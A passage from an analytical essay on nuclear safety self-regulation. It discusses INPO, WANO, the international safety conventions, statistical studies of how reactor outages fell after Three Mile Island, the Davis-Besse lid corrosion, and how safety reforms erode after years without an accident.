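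The title of Rees's book refers to the companies' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all. He calls INPO's method "communitarian regulation". Its members come to share a view of how a responsible company behaves, and they press any member that falls short. Rees considers this a success, though an unusual one, because it depends on conditions many industries lack.

The group has to be small enough for members to know one another. When Wilkinson spoke to the NRC in 1980, 54 companies had paid their dues and about ten more were eligible. In an industry with thousands of firms, a chief executive could get a bad rating without meeting anyone who knew about it. Members must also stand to lose from each other's failures. A restaurant may gain customers when the one next door gives someone food poisoning, but a nuclear company expects to lose public support when another company's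 reactor melts down.

The inspectors must also know the work. Operators find it harder to dismiss someone who has run the same kind of control room than a visitor who has only read the rules. Finally, the group needs the backing of a government regulator. Philadelphia Electric resisted its peers for years, until the NRC took away its income from the plant. INPO's inspectors could describe the problem in more detail than the NRC had, but they could not make delay expensive.

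The same conditions create a risk that the group will protect its members' interests. Devanney thinks INPO does more for safety than the NRC, but he objects that it is a monopoly controlled by the large power companies, which have little reason to welcome new competitors. He would abolish Price-Anderson and let plants choose among rival inspection firms, as shipowners already do, provided their insurers accepted the results. Competition might lower the cost, but owners would have a reason to look for the most lenient inspector their insurers would tolerate. Comparing all the plants would also be harder if several firms rated them.

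### Secrecy and candour

In 1980 Wilkinson told the NRC that INPO's evaluations would become part of the public record. Lee corrected him, saying that each company would decide for itself, but added that every company he had asked intended to publish. The evaluation reports became confidential instead, so people living near Peach Bottom in early 1986 had no way of knowing that the industry's own inspectors had given the plant their lowest rating.

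Campaigners challenged this secrecy in court. INPO had voluntarily given the NRC copies of its reports on safety events, on condition that the agency not release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group linked to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, asked the NRC for the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information. Under a test from 1974, information counted as confidential if releasing it would make it harder for the government to obtain similar information, or would seriously harm the provider's competitive position.

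In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington kept that test for information that the government compels a company to provide, but adopted an easier one for information that a company volunteers. The agency could withhold volunteered information if the provider would not normally release it to the public. INPO's reports met this standard, and the NRC won by seven votes to four. The campaigners had argued that agencies and companies could use voluntary arrangements to hide material from the public that the agency had the power to demand. The majority answered that the act does not require an agency to use that power to make information public.

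INPO's defenders say that secrecy makes people more honest. An engineer who admits a mistake to a visiting colleague may help other plants avoid it, but he will be more guarded if a newspaper or a lawyer might quote him. A company would also fight harder over a published rating, and inspectors might soften their findings to avoid the argument. Blandford and May think INPO balances openness and privacy well, because it keeps the ratings of individual plants private while results about operating procedures are public.

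The argument for confidentiality is convincing for reports of mistakes, since other plants need to know what happened but rarely who did it. It is less convincing for ratings. Philadelphia Electric was defensive with INPO in private for years, and even tried to withhold its own investigation, so confidentiality did not make its managers candid. INPO could publish each rating several years later, when a chief executive would have less to fear from it. That would be too late to warn a plant's neighbours, but outsiders could check whether INPO had given low ratings to the plants that later got into trouble.

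### The reactor companies that have not joined

INPO's influence over the industry is now less certain because some of the newest reactor companies have not joined. The Energy Department authorises test reactors itself under a pilot programme, and President Trump set a goal of starting at least three of them by 4 July 2026. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found in April that only one of nine companies in the pilot programme, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

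Among the others, Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme, perhaps that year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy left the possibility open. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy gave no clear answer, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply. An adviser to Aalo said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president, said the institute had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies and was in early talks with another five.

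Since then, developers have started reactors faster than they have joined INPO. Tomorrow's World Today's *Four U.S. Nuclear Companies Recognized for Critical Milestone* reports that Antares, Valar, Aalo and a newer participant, Deployable Energy, all achieved a sustained chain reaction by the July deadline. On 21 July, TerraPower's *CEO Statement* (2026) announced that INPO had accepted the company, which is building a 345-megawatt plant in Wyoming, as an operating member, the first developer of advanced reactors to be admitted. This does not change Camacho's count, because TerraPower was already in the supplier programme in April and was not one of the nine pilot companies.

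The newcomers have some reason to wait before joining INPO. It developed its methods at large water-cooled plants with hundreds of staff. A test reactor running briefly at low power produces little decay heat, and a company with only a design has no operators to inspect. People who have never had to pay for an unplanned shutdown will also see membership as an expense.

The start-ups also have weaker financial ties to other reactor owners. Price-Anderson's shared payments apply only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts of electricity, and several of the start-ups plan much smaller ones. Owners of large plants would not have to contribute to claims after an accident at one of these small reactors, and its owner would not have to contribute after an accident at a large plant. An accident could still turn voters against all reactors, but a start-up with one product and little revenue has less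 to lose from that than a company with 20 working plants. It may also expect an accident of its own to bankrupt it, whatever other owners think.

Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure, since they use INPO's practices to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. The NRC could supply more by asking every commercial operator to show that it has an inspection system as demanding as INPO's. However, POWER Magazine's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026* (2026) reports that the agency plans to cut its own routine inspections of existing plants by 40 per cent. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, who worked at INPO on loan before his appointment, has defended fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is reasonable for companies that INPO inspects every two years, but it doesn't apply to companies that haven't joined.

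## How WANO works across borders

INPO's founders feared that an accident at another American company's plant would ruin them. After Chernobyl, power companies in other countries had reason to fear accidents abroad. Italy had no Soviet-type reactors, but its voters turned against nuclear power in a November 1987 referendum, and by 1990 the country had closed its plants.

### From Paris to Moscow

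The month before the Italian vote, power company executives met in Paris and set up a committee to plan a worldwide association of reactor operators. Walter Marshall chaired the committee. He was a physicist who ran the Central Electricity Generating Board, the state power generator for England and Wales. According to a chronology in Nuclear Engineering International, the committee first met in London that December and chose the name World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). In 1988 it drafted a charter that required every member to provide information as well as receive it, and 144 companies signed.

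WANO held its inaugural meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and Marshall became its first chairman. The Soviet authorities, who had hidden the 1975 accident at Leningrad even from their own operators, were now hosting foreign companies that expected to read Soviet event reports.

WANO began with visits, and within two years every Soviet nuclear plant had sent staff to plants in the West and hosted Western staff, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Some of these plants continued to work together in pairs. WANO opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. It borrowed many of its methods from INPO, whose staff often lead WANO's review teams. Zack Pate, who wrote the letter about Peach Bottom, became WANO's chairman in 1997.

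### Reviews and reports

In a WANO peer review, experienced staff from other operators judge a plant against the best practice they know, much as INPO's inspectors do. WANO held the first review in 1992 at Paks, in Hungary. Reviews were voluntary, and WANO took until the end of 2009 to review every commercial plant in the world once. By then INPO was inspecting each American reactor about every two years.

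Members also send reports of events to their regional centre, which checks them and passes them to the other members. When WANO sees a serious danger or a pattern, it issues a Significant Operating Experience Report with recommendations, and review teams later check whether members have followed them.

Six days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, WANO asked every plant to verify that it could cope with floods and a total loss of power. Within two months, every commercial plant except Fukushima Daiichi and its neighbour Fukushima Daini had answered. WANO's managing director, George Felgate, summarised the replies in a talk that August. His slides, *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), list 218 gaps involving equipment that plants would need after an earthquake but that was not qualified to survive one. Another 79 involved emergency equipment that was unavailable or did not work. This is good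 evidence for WANO's claim that operators are frank with one another, since few companies would have disclosed so much so quickly to the press.

### The same method with less force

| | INPO | WANO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal setting | One country, with one nuclear regulator | More than 30 countries, each with its own laws and regulator |
| When a member ignores findings | Extra visits, then pressure from other chief executives and an appeal to the company's board | Follow-up visits and special reports, then an appeal to the company's board |
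| Insurers | Ratings affect premiums and cover | No ratings until after Fukushima; confidential since then |
| Shared liability | Owners of large reactors contribute to claims after another owner's accident | No worldwide equivalent |
| Chief executives | Learn one another's ratings at an annual conference | Receive a confidential rating of their own plants; members hold a general meeting every two years |

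The first row of the table probably matters most. At Peach Bottom, INPO complained for more than two years, but the company changed its management only after the NRC shut down the plant. WANO also depends on a regulator to make delay expensive, but has to rely on each country's own. Its reviewers therefore have the least support in countries with weak regulators, such as Japan before 2011, where plants most need outside criticism.

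Operators share some risk across borders. Germany, for example, shut eight reactors in 2011 because of the accident at Fukushima. But the risk is uneven, and a chief executive who expects his government to keep building after a foreign accident has less reason to press a foreign colleague on safety. More than half of the 73 reactors under construction in mid-2026 were in China, according to the Turkish newspaper report *Elektrikte yenilenebilir üretim küreselde nükleeri geçti* (Hangül, 2026). Japan made its other nuclear companies help pay compensation after Fukushima, but no law required operators abroad to contribute.

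Peter Prozesky, who became WANO's chief executive in 2016, responded to such doubts in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International. He said every commercial operator has joined WANO, although membership is voluntary. He also defended keeping WANO's reports secret, arguing that staff would stop talking openly to reviewers if the reports became public. National regulators enforce the minimum standards, he said, while WANO's reports concentrate on how far a plant falls short of the best.

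Universal membership is valuable because news of an event at any plant can in principle reach every other plant. It is limited evidence of how demanding WANO is, since companies also join associations that require little of them. The World Nuclear Association puts WANO's fees at about 5 per cent of what a typical member pays for insurance. Universal membership also makes expulsion an awkward threat, because WANO would lose access to the plants that most worried it if it expelled its worst operator.

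WANO's leaders have disagreed about whether to publish its reviews. Vladimir Asmolov, then its president, said in June 2012 that it should. Jacques Regaldo, who became chairman the next year, told the journalist Will Dalrymple that this would not happen soon. He also declined to share the results of a review of WANO's own offices. Protecting workers who admit mistakes is a good reason to keep plant reviews secret, but it hardly applies to a review of WANO's headquarters.

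### What the reviewers saw at Fukushima

TEPCO reported in 2013 that WANO teams had reviewed Fukushima Daiichi twice, Fukushima Daini once and TEPCO's head office once before the accident. Most of the improvements that these and other outside reviewers asked for concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control. The teams may well have been right about what they looked at. INPO (2012) described both plants as well maintained and well organised on the morning of the tsunami.

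The design basis was outside WANO's scope, so it was not the reviewers' job to ask how high a wave Fukushima Daiichi could withstand or why so much of its electrical equipment was in basements. In 1991 seawater had leaked from a corroded pipe at Unit 1, spread through the building and disabled an emergency diesel generator. Repairs took two months, and the event was rated 0 on the International Nuclear Event Scale. A reviewer free to discuss design could have pointed to this leak and asked what a larger flood would do.

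More frequent visits alone might not have helped. TEPCO admitted that its nuclear division was always under some review or audit, and that employees seemed to concentrate on avoiding findings because follow-up inspections added to their work. When a review team made a finding, employees dealt with it neatly without looking for the cause.

Japanese operators knew about the flood at Le Blayais and the protection that European plants had added since, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), which concluded that TEPCO could and should have added similar protection. Lack of information from abroad therefore doesn't explain the failure either. WANO spreads operating experience, so it had little more to offer a company that already had the information and did not act on it.

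WANO's wider record was also patchy. In his 2011 talk, which included a slide with the question "Did WANO fail?", Felgate said that 21 stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. About 30 reactors never reported any events. Sixty-two per cent of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience the industry already had.

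By October 2011, WANO's official position was that the Fukushima accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had exposed gaps in its work, including emergency preparedness and some design issues, according to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*. That position is fair only if one accepts the limits that WANO's members had set on what it could examine. Laurent Stricker, its chairman at the time of the accident, had been blunter that April. Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011) reports his view that the industry had been overconfident, and that WANO had learned the lessons of earlier accidents for running reactors but not for designing them.

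### The changes of 2011

At a meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011, WANO's members voted unanimously to make the association larger and stricter. It would review each plant every four years instead of every six, with a follow-up visit in between. Reviewers would examine emergency plans, preparations for severe accidents, the storage of used fuel and some aspects of design. WANO would also review every member's head office within six years and give each plant a grade.

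WANO appears to have carried out most of this. It turned the decisions into 12 projects and had closed ten of them by 2015. It planned to expand its staff from 170 in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2014. Regaldo told Dalrymple in 2013 that no reactors remained silent. WANO reported in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) that every member had received a corporate review by 2018.

The promise to look at design was scaled back the most. WANO does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it. Its reviewers check whether the owner properly manages the safety features already judged necessary. In 2010 a team with this remit could have confirmed that Fukushima Daiichi was ready for a 5.7-metre tsunami without asking whether the plant should prepare for a larger one.

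Prozesky claimed only that WANO would now have "a better chance" of noticing problems like Fukushima's, and the new attention to emergencies supports that claim. A reviewer can ask what the crew would do if the plant lost electricity for any reason. TEPCO later conceded that it had lacked the training and equipment to handle such a loss, so the question would have exposed a weakness.

Nearly all the evidence that WANO kept its promises comes from WANO itself. Outsiders can learn how many visits it made, but they can't read the findings or see whether a plant's grade improved. In 2011 the members agreed to sanctions for companies that did not meet their obligations, but outsiders have little way to tell whether WANO has used them.

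WANO can circulate only the reports that plants send it, so it relies on honest plant managers, as an event in South Korea soon showed. In February 2012, during refuelling at Kori 1, human error cut off outside power. One emergency generator failed to start and the other was out of service for maintenance. The plant had no alternating current for 12 minutes, and the reactor's water warmed from 37°C to 58°C before cooling resumed. The station manager hid the power loss from both the regulator and his own company (Felgate 2012, *Post-Fukushima WANO*). The plant's owner had a representative on the WANO commission that drew up the 2011 changes.

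### Newcomers and new plants

Companies starting their first reactor are often keen to learn from others. In 2013, before they had chosen a type of reactor, Saudi officials pressed WANO to let them join. New plants also need the help, because their staff must learn to think like operators rather than builders. The World Nuclear Association notes that the reactors at Three Mile Island and Greifswald were both almost new when they had their accidents.

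WANO reviews new reactors before they start up. It had completed 13 of these reviews by 2013, and it opened an office in Hong Kong to be close to China's construction sites. It later began sending experts while plants were still being built. Prozesky thought that companies in countries with no nuclear power needed more support than established operators adding a reactor or new companies in countries with an experienced regulator.

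In 2025 José Gago succeeded Tom Mitchell as WANO's chairman. World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* reports that the organisation was already moving from relying mainly on a full review every few years to more regular contact with members. It was also setting up a fifth regional centre, in Shanghai, and had created new kinds of membership for newcomers, including developers of small reactors. More frequent contact could help with the problem at TEPCO, where staff prepared for each inspection and then returned to their usual practices, but it could also add to the workload that made them resent inspections.

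Mitchell was proud that the industry had stayed united through the war in Ukraine, in which Russian forces occupied a Ukrainian nuclear plant. WANO says it now has more than 125 members. INPO claims to include every commercial operator. Some American start-ups have run test reactors without joining INPO, which does not yet contradict that claim but could once they sell electricity.

### What governments agreed

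Governments responded to Chernobyl faster than the companies did. In September 1986, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. The first requires a country to give prompt notice of an accident that could send significant radioactivity across a border. The Soviet Union had taken more than two days to announce the Chernobyl accident, and did so only after a Swedish plant detected the fallout. The second convention sets out how countries ask for and offer help, though a country that receives a request may decline it.

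The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, sets general safety standards for reactors, which the other two conventions do not. It covers siting, design, operation and emergency plans, and it requires countries to keep the regulation of nuclear power effectively separate from its promotion. Every three years each government reports on its progress, and the others question it at a meeting in Vienna. The convention has no penalties and relies on the countries' common interest in safety.

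Japan belonged to the convention from the start, but until 2012, through the first five of these review meetings, its regulator remained part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The meetings may also have become less useful. INSAG's *The Fukushima Accident*, a July 2011 letter to the head of the IAEA, passed on criticism that recent meetings had been less productive than the first.

Switzerland then proposed an amendment requiring new reactors to be designed to prevent long-term contamination outside the plant, and owners of existing reactors to pursue the same goal when upgrading them. The United States and other governments opposed it. In February 2015 the parties settled for the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which sets a similar goal for new reactors and calls for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones. The declaration is not legally binding and each country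 decides what is practicable, so American regulators could accept it without requiring filtered vents.

The IAEA also sends teams to review plants and regulators, but only when a government invites them. Fukushima Daiichi never had an IAEA operational review. INSAG urged all countries to invite such teams regularly and to publish the results routinely, which is more openness than WANO allows. Some countries new to nuclear power do invite them, including the United Arab Emirates, whose first reactor began commercial operation in 2021. A team there praised the regulator's programme for learning from experience but wanted better analysis of human and organisational factors, according to WAM's *IAEA recognises UAE's progress in nuclear safety* (2026).

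Neither WANO nor the IAEA can inspect a plant without permission, or order its owner to build a higher sea wall or shut down a reactor. None of these agreements gives one government those powers over another. Foreign governments got Soviet-designed reactors closed in Bulgaria and Slovakia, and at Ignalina in Lithuania, by making closure a condition of joining the European Union. They could not use that condition with Russia, which was not applying to join.

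## Whether the reforms made plants safer

American nuclear plants run far more reliably than they did before INPO existed. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015), James Ellis, a former president of INPO, summed up the improvement as "63/92, 7/0, 1/6th". His slide didn't label the numbers, but other figures suggest what they measure.

The figures 63 and 92 are percentages. Another of his slides shows that from 2007 to 2014 the median American reactor was available to produce about 91 per cent of its maximum output. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* uses a similar measure, output as a share of the maximum possible, which was 48 per cent in 1971 and averaged 90 per cent in the decade to about 2011. American plants have stayed near that level since.

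The fall from 7 to 0 fits the number of unplanned scrams per year at a typical reactor, and "1/6th" probably means that workers' radiation dose fell to a sixth of its earlier level. If the zero is a median, at least half the reactors had no scrams that year, but the others could still have had some. When scrams happen at random, the median is zero as long as the average is below 0.69 per reactor, so 100 reactors could have nearly 70 scrams a year.

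Workers also have few accidents. Reliabilityweb gives a rate of 0.09 accidents per 200,000 working hours in 2010, or about one a year for every 1,100 full-time staff. However, most such accidents have nothing to do with cooling the core.

### Unplanned outages after Three Mile Island

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) tested whether American reactors became less likely to stop unexpectedly after 1979. The study followed 47 plants from 1976 to 1991 and timed 5,349 operating spells, each lasting from a start-up to the next shutdown. All the plants were already running by 1976, so the average could not improve because of newer, better reactors joining the sample.

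A simple count of outages can mislead, because a plant that is shut for a year cannot stop unexpectedly. Reactors are also more likely to stop in the first days after a start-up, or after a long repair. David and colleagues allowed for this with a Cox proportional hazards model, which medical researchers often use to compare patients' survival. The hazard is the chance that a reactor stops unexpectedly in the next moment, given that it has run for *t* days so far:

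h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(a + bx)

Here h₀(t) is the pattern that all the plants share. Each plant has a separate value of *a* for each period, and *bx* adjusts for the time since the last refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year. Comparing a plant's *a* in two periods shows how much its risk changed.

In the table, the last row gives the study's estimates of average risk. The other rows follow from averages that David and colleagues published.

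| | 1976–79 | 1980–85 | 1986–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average operating spell | 26 days | 33 days | 53 days |
| Unplanned outages per year of running | 10.2 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Unplanned scrams per year of running | 7.3 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Share of time running | about 75% | about 66% | about 67% |
| Risk of unplanned outage, adjusted | 1 | 0.80 | 0.51 |

The adjusted risk fell by about half (95 per cent confidence interval 44 to 54 per cent), with most of the fall after 1985.

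However, the plants did not spend more time running. Some were shut for years, and Browns Ferry 1 in Alabama did not run between 1986 and 1991. At these older plants, the rise in output that Ellis described must have come mostly after 1991, when scrams were already much rarer. The drop in scrams and the rise in output may therefore have different causes.

### Were the reforms responsible?

David and colleagues give the timing of the improvement as one reason to credit the reforms, though they say their results can't settle the question. Plants usually improve as their staff find and fix early faults, but earlier studies had found that this progress slows sharply after about ten years. These plants improved faster as they entered their second decade, when the new training and equipment would have been taking effect. American companies had 12 full-scale control-room simulators in 1979 and 71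 by 1988, and the number of training staff grew eightfold in a decade.

Their other reason is that the riskiest plants improved most. Risk at Palisades, in Michigan, fell from 2.13 times the original average to 0.89 times. Of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The NRC and INPO pressed hardest on plants with poor records, so their efforts should have produced this pattern.

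Luck could produce some of the same pattern. A plant that had an unlucky run in 1976–79 would probably look better later even if nothing had changed, an effect called regression to the mean. David and colleagues reject this explanation because plants with exceptionally good records did not get worse.

Their answer is not fully convincing. Even if every plant's risk had halved, a plant that had been lucky in its early years could appear not to have improved. The only three plants whose estimated risk rose were among the six with the best early records, which is consistent with regression to the mean. But regression to the mean cannot explain why the average for all the plants fell by half.

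Operators might also have reduced scrams by letting reactors keep running through faults that would once have shut them down. David and colleagues think this unlikely, because the safety systems trip automatically at set limits and the NRC was watching closely. Some plants did relax those limits after installing more accurate instruments, which removed false alarms. This was still a benefit, because every scram strains the equipment and something else could fail in the process.

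Closing weak plants explains little of the fall in outages. Seven of the 47 plants closed for good between 1989 and 1998, including both reactors at Zion in Illinois. By the study's estimates, their average risk in 1986–91 was about 0.54, close to the average of 0.51 for all 47. Closures could have had a larger effect on average output, because a plant that spends years under repair lowers the average until its owner closes it.

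Ownership also became more concentrated. INPO had 54 paying members in 1980 and 26 by the time of Ellis's talk. This could have helped, because management seems to matter a great deal. At ten of the study's 11 sites with more than one reactor, the reactors did not differ significantly, while similar reactors under different owners often did. But much of the consolidation came after 1991, too late to explain the earlier fall in scrams.

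The reforms' effect on safety is hard to measure mainly because they applied to every American plant, leaving no comparison group. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat Three Mile Island as a natural experiment, a sudden change that owners had not expected. But this approach only compares plants before and after the accident, so anything else that changed in the 1980s could have contributed to any difference. It also can't separate INPO's effect from the NRC's, because both began putting pressure on the same plants at about the same time.

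Camacho reports that the NRC's current chairman, Ho Nieh, gives INPO much of the credit. Camacho also cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That research is almost certainly a master's thesis, *The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998). Khan built a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and its members, and linked it to an existing model of a power company.

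A simulation like this can show how sharing reports might improve a plant and how long that might take. But the modeller has to decide beforehand how strongly a company responds to what it learns, so the simulation can't show that INPO caused the improvement at real plants. If Khan had assumed that every company behaved like Philadelphia Electric, the owner of Peach Bottom, the simulated benefit would presumably have been small.

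Regulators had also tightened their demands before the accident. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, found that reactors that took longer to get an operating licence went on to report fewer minor safety incidents. A 1 per cent longer review was associated with 0.4 per cent fewer incidents, so doubling the review time would correspond to about a quarter fewer. Benson controlled for age and technical differences but does not claim to have shown causation. Longer reviews might have made plants safer, or something else about the plant or its owner might have affected both the review time and the number of incidents.

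### Profit as a reason for safety

Avoiding shutdowns also saves money, so even an owner with no interest in safety would have a good reason to prevent scrams. David and colleagues estimated that owners of the 27 plants that improved significantly spent $48 million a year less on replacement electricity. Jeff Place of INPO recently put the cost of recovering from even a simple scram at about $10 million.

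Economists could study this motive because about half of American reactors changed owners in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Power companies with regulated prices sold or transferred them to companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. Regulators had often let the old owners recover their costs from customers, so an outage cost them less than it would cost the new owners. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners.

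*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the sold plants with the others before and after the sales. If events at the sold plants fell from four a year to two, for example, while events at the others fell from four to three, the estimated effect of the sales would be one fewer event a year at each sold plant. Subtracting the change at the other plants removes any nationwide trend, including the effects of INPO and the NRC, as long as both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales.

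The sold plants had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions than the comparison predicted, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. According to earlier research that Hausman cites, the same plants also increased their output by 10 percentage points, so they had fewer problems while running for longer.

The improvement in safety now looks doubtful. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of the research that reported it. They found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Because the result depends on those two years, it is weak evidence that competition made plants safer. But it does not show that competition made plants more dangerous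 either, which was the original fear.

There is better evidence that the new owners wanted more output. Tsai found in *Electricity Market Restructuring and Investment in Nuclear Power Generation* that deregulation encouraged companies to invest in raising their reactors' maximum power. But the effect of the profit motive is hard to separate from that of better management, because several buyers already ran other nuclear plants and brought their methods with them.

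Enforcement figures need extra caution. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that NRC fines and findings of violations fell markedly in the late 1990s, after members of Congress threatened the agency's budget. If so, the national fall partly reflects a more lenient regulator rather than safer plants. This affects Hausman's comparison less, because the NRC supervised both groups of plants.

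Hausman adds that her explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs, since it has little future income from the plant to protect.

### The limits of a good record

All these studies rely on events that happen often enough to count, such as unplanned outages, but a plant with few outages can still have a flaw that could contribute to a serious accident. Before the accident at Three Mile Island's Unit 2, Unit 1 had the lowest risk of unplanned outages of the 47 plants, a quarter of the average. Yet it belonged to the same company as Unit 2 and had the same valve flaw that contributed to the accident.

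Outage risk was a better indicator of safety problems at Peach Bottom, where the NRC found operators asleep in 1987. Its two reactors had the third and fourth highest outage risks of the group in 1986–91, though restarting after a two-year shutdown may have caused some of those outages. Unplanned outages can reveal poor maintenance and careless operation, but they are much less likely to reveal a fault that has no effect until it causes or worsens an accident.

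### Davis-Besse, 2002

Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant where a relief valve had stuck open in 1977, later had a fault of this kind. Its reactor vessel had a steel lid about six inches thick, with a thin stainless steel lining. Tubes called nozzles passed through the lid to the control rods. The nozzles were made of a nickel alloy known to crack, and cooling water leaked through the cracks. The water contained boric acid, which operators add to absorb neutrons. As the water evaporated, the acid became concentrated and corroded the steel.

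In early 2001, inspectors found dangerous cracks around nozzles at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors about their inspections and wanted the plants most at risk to check their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown planned for the spring. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it, and the two sides agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February 2002. The agency's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to limit the company's financial losses.

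After the shutdown, workers found a hole in the lid about the size of a football. Blandford and May report that in places only the lining, three-eighths of an inch thick, was left to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the core would have lost cooling water and depended on the emergency system to replace it. The hole was also close to the control rods, so a burst might have made it harder to shut the reactor down.

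The staff had seen signs of the leak for years. Fine rust had clogged the radiation monitors' filters inside the containment, and workers were changing the filters every few days instead of once a month. Boric acid deposits had built up on the lid, and employees had not removed them all at earlier refuellings. Blandford and May think the company probably ignored such signs because it put production ahead of safety.

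FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections, describing them as more complete than they were. In 2006 a grand jury indicted two former employees and a contractor for hiding evidence from the agency. Juries later convicted both employees and acquitted the contractor. The company admitted that its staff had made false statements and agreed to pay $28 million.

Despite the concealment, Blandford and May blame the NRC and INPO as well as the company. An NRC task force found that the agency and the American industry knew too little about similar nozzle problems abroad, and had sometimes wrongly decided that those problems did not apply to American plants. The task force made 51 recommendations, of which the NRC accepted 49.

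INPO should have been well placed to notice clogged filters and postponed cleaning, since its inspectors looked at maintenance and had seen how other plants handled such problems. Its rating of Davis-Besse is not public. A high rating would mean that INPO's ratings had the same weakness as the outage figures, while a low one would mean that its inspectors saw a problem but INPO failed to get the plant to fix it, as had happened at Peach Bottom.

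The usual indicators could not have revealed the hole. The leak was too small to require a shutdown, so the reactor kept producing electricity and its time on line looked good. Even the February shutdown would have counted as planned in a study like David and colleagues'.

Davis-Besse also complicates the argument that profit makes owners careful. FirstEnergy avoided an inspection at the end of 2001 and kept the plant running for a few more weeks. It then had to replace the lid, and the plant did not restart until March 2004. Cleaning and inspecting the lid early would have been more profitable over several years, but the cost of stopping was immediate and managers did not know how much steel had corroded away.

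The discovery did help another plant. In 2003, inspectors at the South Texas Project found what looked like boron deposits near two instrument tubes at the bottom of a reactor vessel, where nobody had expected a leak. Blandford and May credit this find to better visual inspection methods developed after Davis-Besse. It is direct evidence that plants learned to find one kind of hidden damage, an improvement that scram and output figures don't measure.

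### From fewer scrams to fewer meltdowns

Fewer scrams should mean fewer meltdowns, because many of the sequences that lead to core damage begin with a scram or the fault that caused it. If scrams fall by 90 per cent and the backup systems work as well as before, the risk from those sequences also falls by 90 per cent.

How much a fall in scrams lowers the total risk of core damage depends on how much of that risk begins with scrams. If nine-tenths of it begins with ordinary scrams, making them 90 per cent rarer cuts the total by 81 per cent. If only half begins that way, and the rest comes from floods, earthquakes and hidden corrosion, the total falls by 45 per cent. The record of scrams is the same in both cases, so analysts need a risk model to estimate which is closer to the truth.

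The NRC's list of near misses is better evidence. It has far fewer significant precursors since 1990 than from the 1980s alone. The number of reactors changed little over that time, and a fall this large is hard to attribute to chance. But the agency can score only the faults that someone has discovered, and in January 2002 the list did not include the hole at Davis-Besse because nobody had found it yet.

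There is very strong evidence that American plants became more reliable, and good evidence that the reforms of the 1980s contributed, although nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, the NRC or the owners' own interest. Severe accidents that start with ordinary equipment failures have almost certainly become less likely. None of these studies can show that accidents that start with a rare flood or a hidden crack have also become less likely.

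## How reforms weaken when no accident follows

The good safety record of American nuclear plants has become a reason to inspect them less. Inspectors, spare pumps and emergency drills have a visible cost every year, but if one of them prevents an accident, nobody knows. After enough years without an accident, a plant manager or a member of Congress will reasonably ask what the money is buying, and it is hard to give them an answer.

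### What a clean decade can show

The United States has about 95 power reactors, which together run for about 950 reactor-years in a decade. At a core damage rate of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in a decade is 0.095, and the chance of none is e^(−0.095), or 91 per cent. If the rate doubles, the chance of none is still 83 per cent. Suppose someone thinks a cut in inspections is equally likely to have doubled the rate or left it unchanged. After ten years without a core melt, she should lower the probability of a doubling from 50 per cent to 48 per cent.

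A series of cuts could pass the same test. Suppose a regulator relaxed its rules after every decade without a core melt and unknowingly doubled the risk each time. In the third decade the risk would be four times its original level, but the chance of getting through all three decades without a core melt would still be 51 per cent. If none occurred, the regulator could truthfully report at each review that the last relaxation had done no visible harm.

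By the rule of three, it would take 15,000 reactor-years without a core melt to rule out the doubled rate, or nearly 160 years with today's reactors. Supporters of strict rules also can't cite a decade without a core melt as strong evidence for heavy inspection, since lighter inspection would probably have had the same result.

### Drug companies after a serious error

*Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler, 2015) studied this kind of drift in drug companies, which make serious errors often enough to count. Avnet's *Never Again…*, a summary of the study, reports that 33 per cent of the 146 companies had a serious drug error between 1997 and 2004. After an error, these companies tested their drugs more and applied for fewer patents, which the researchers used as a sign of attention to innovation.

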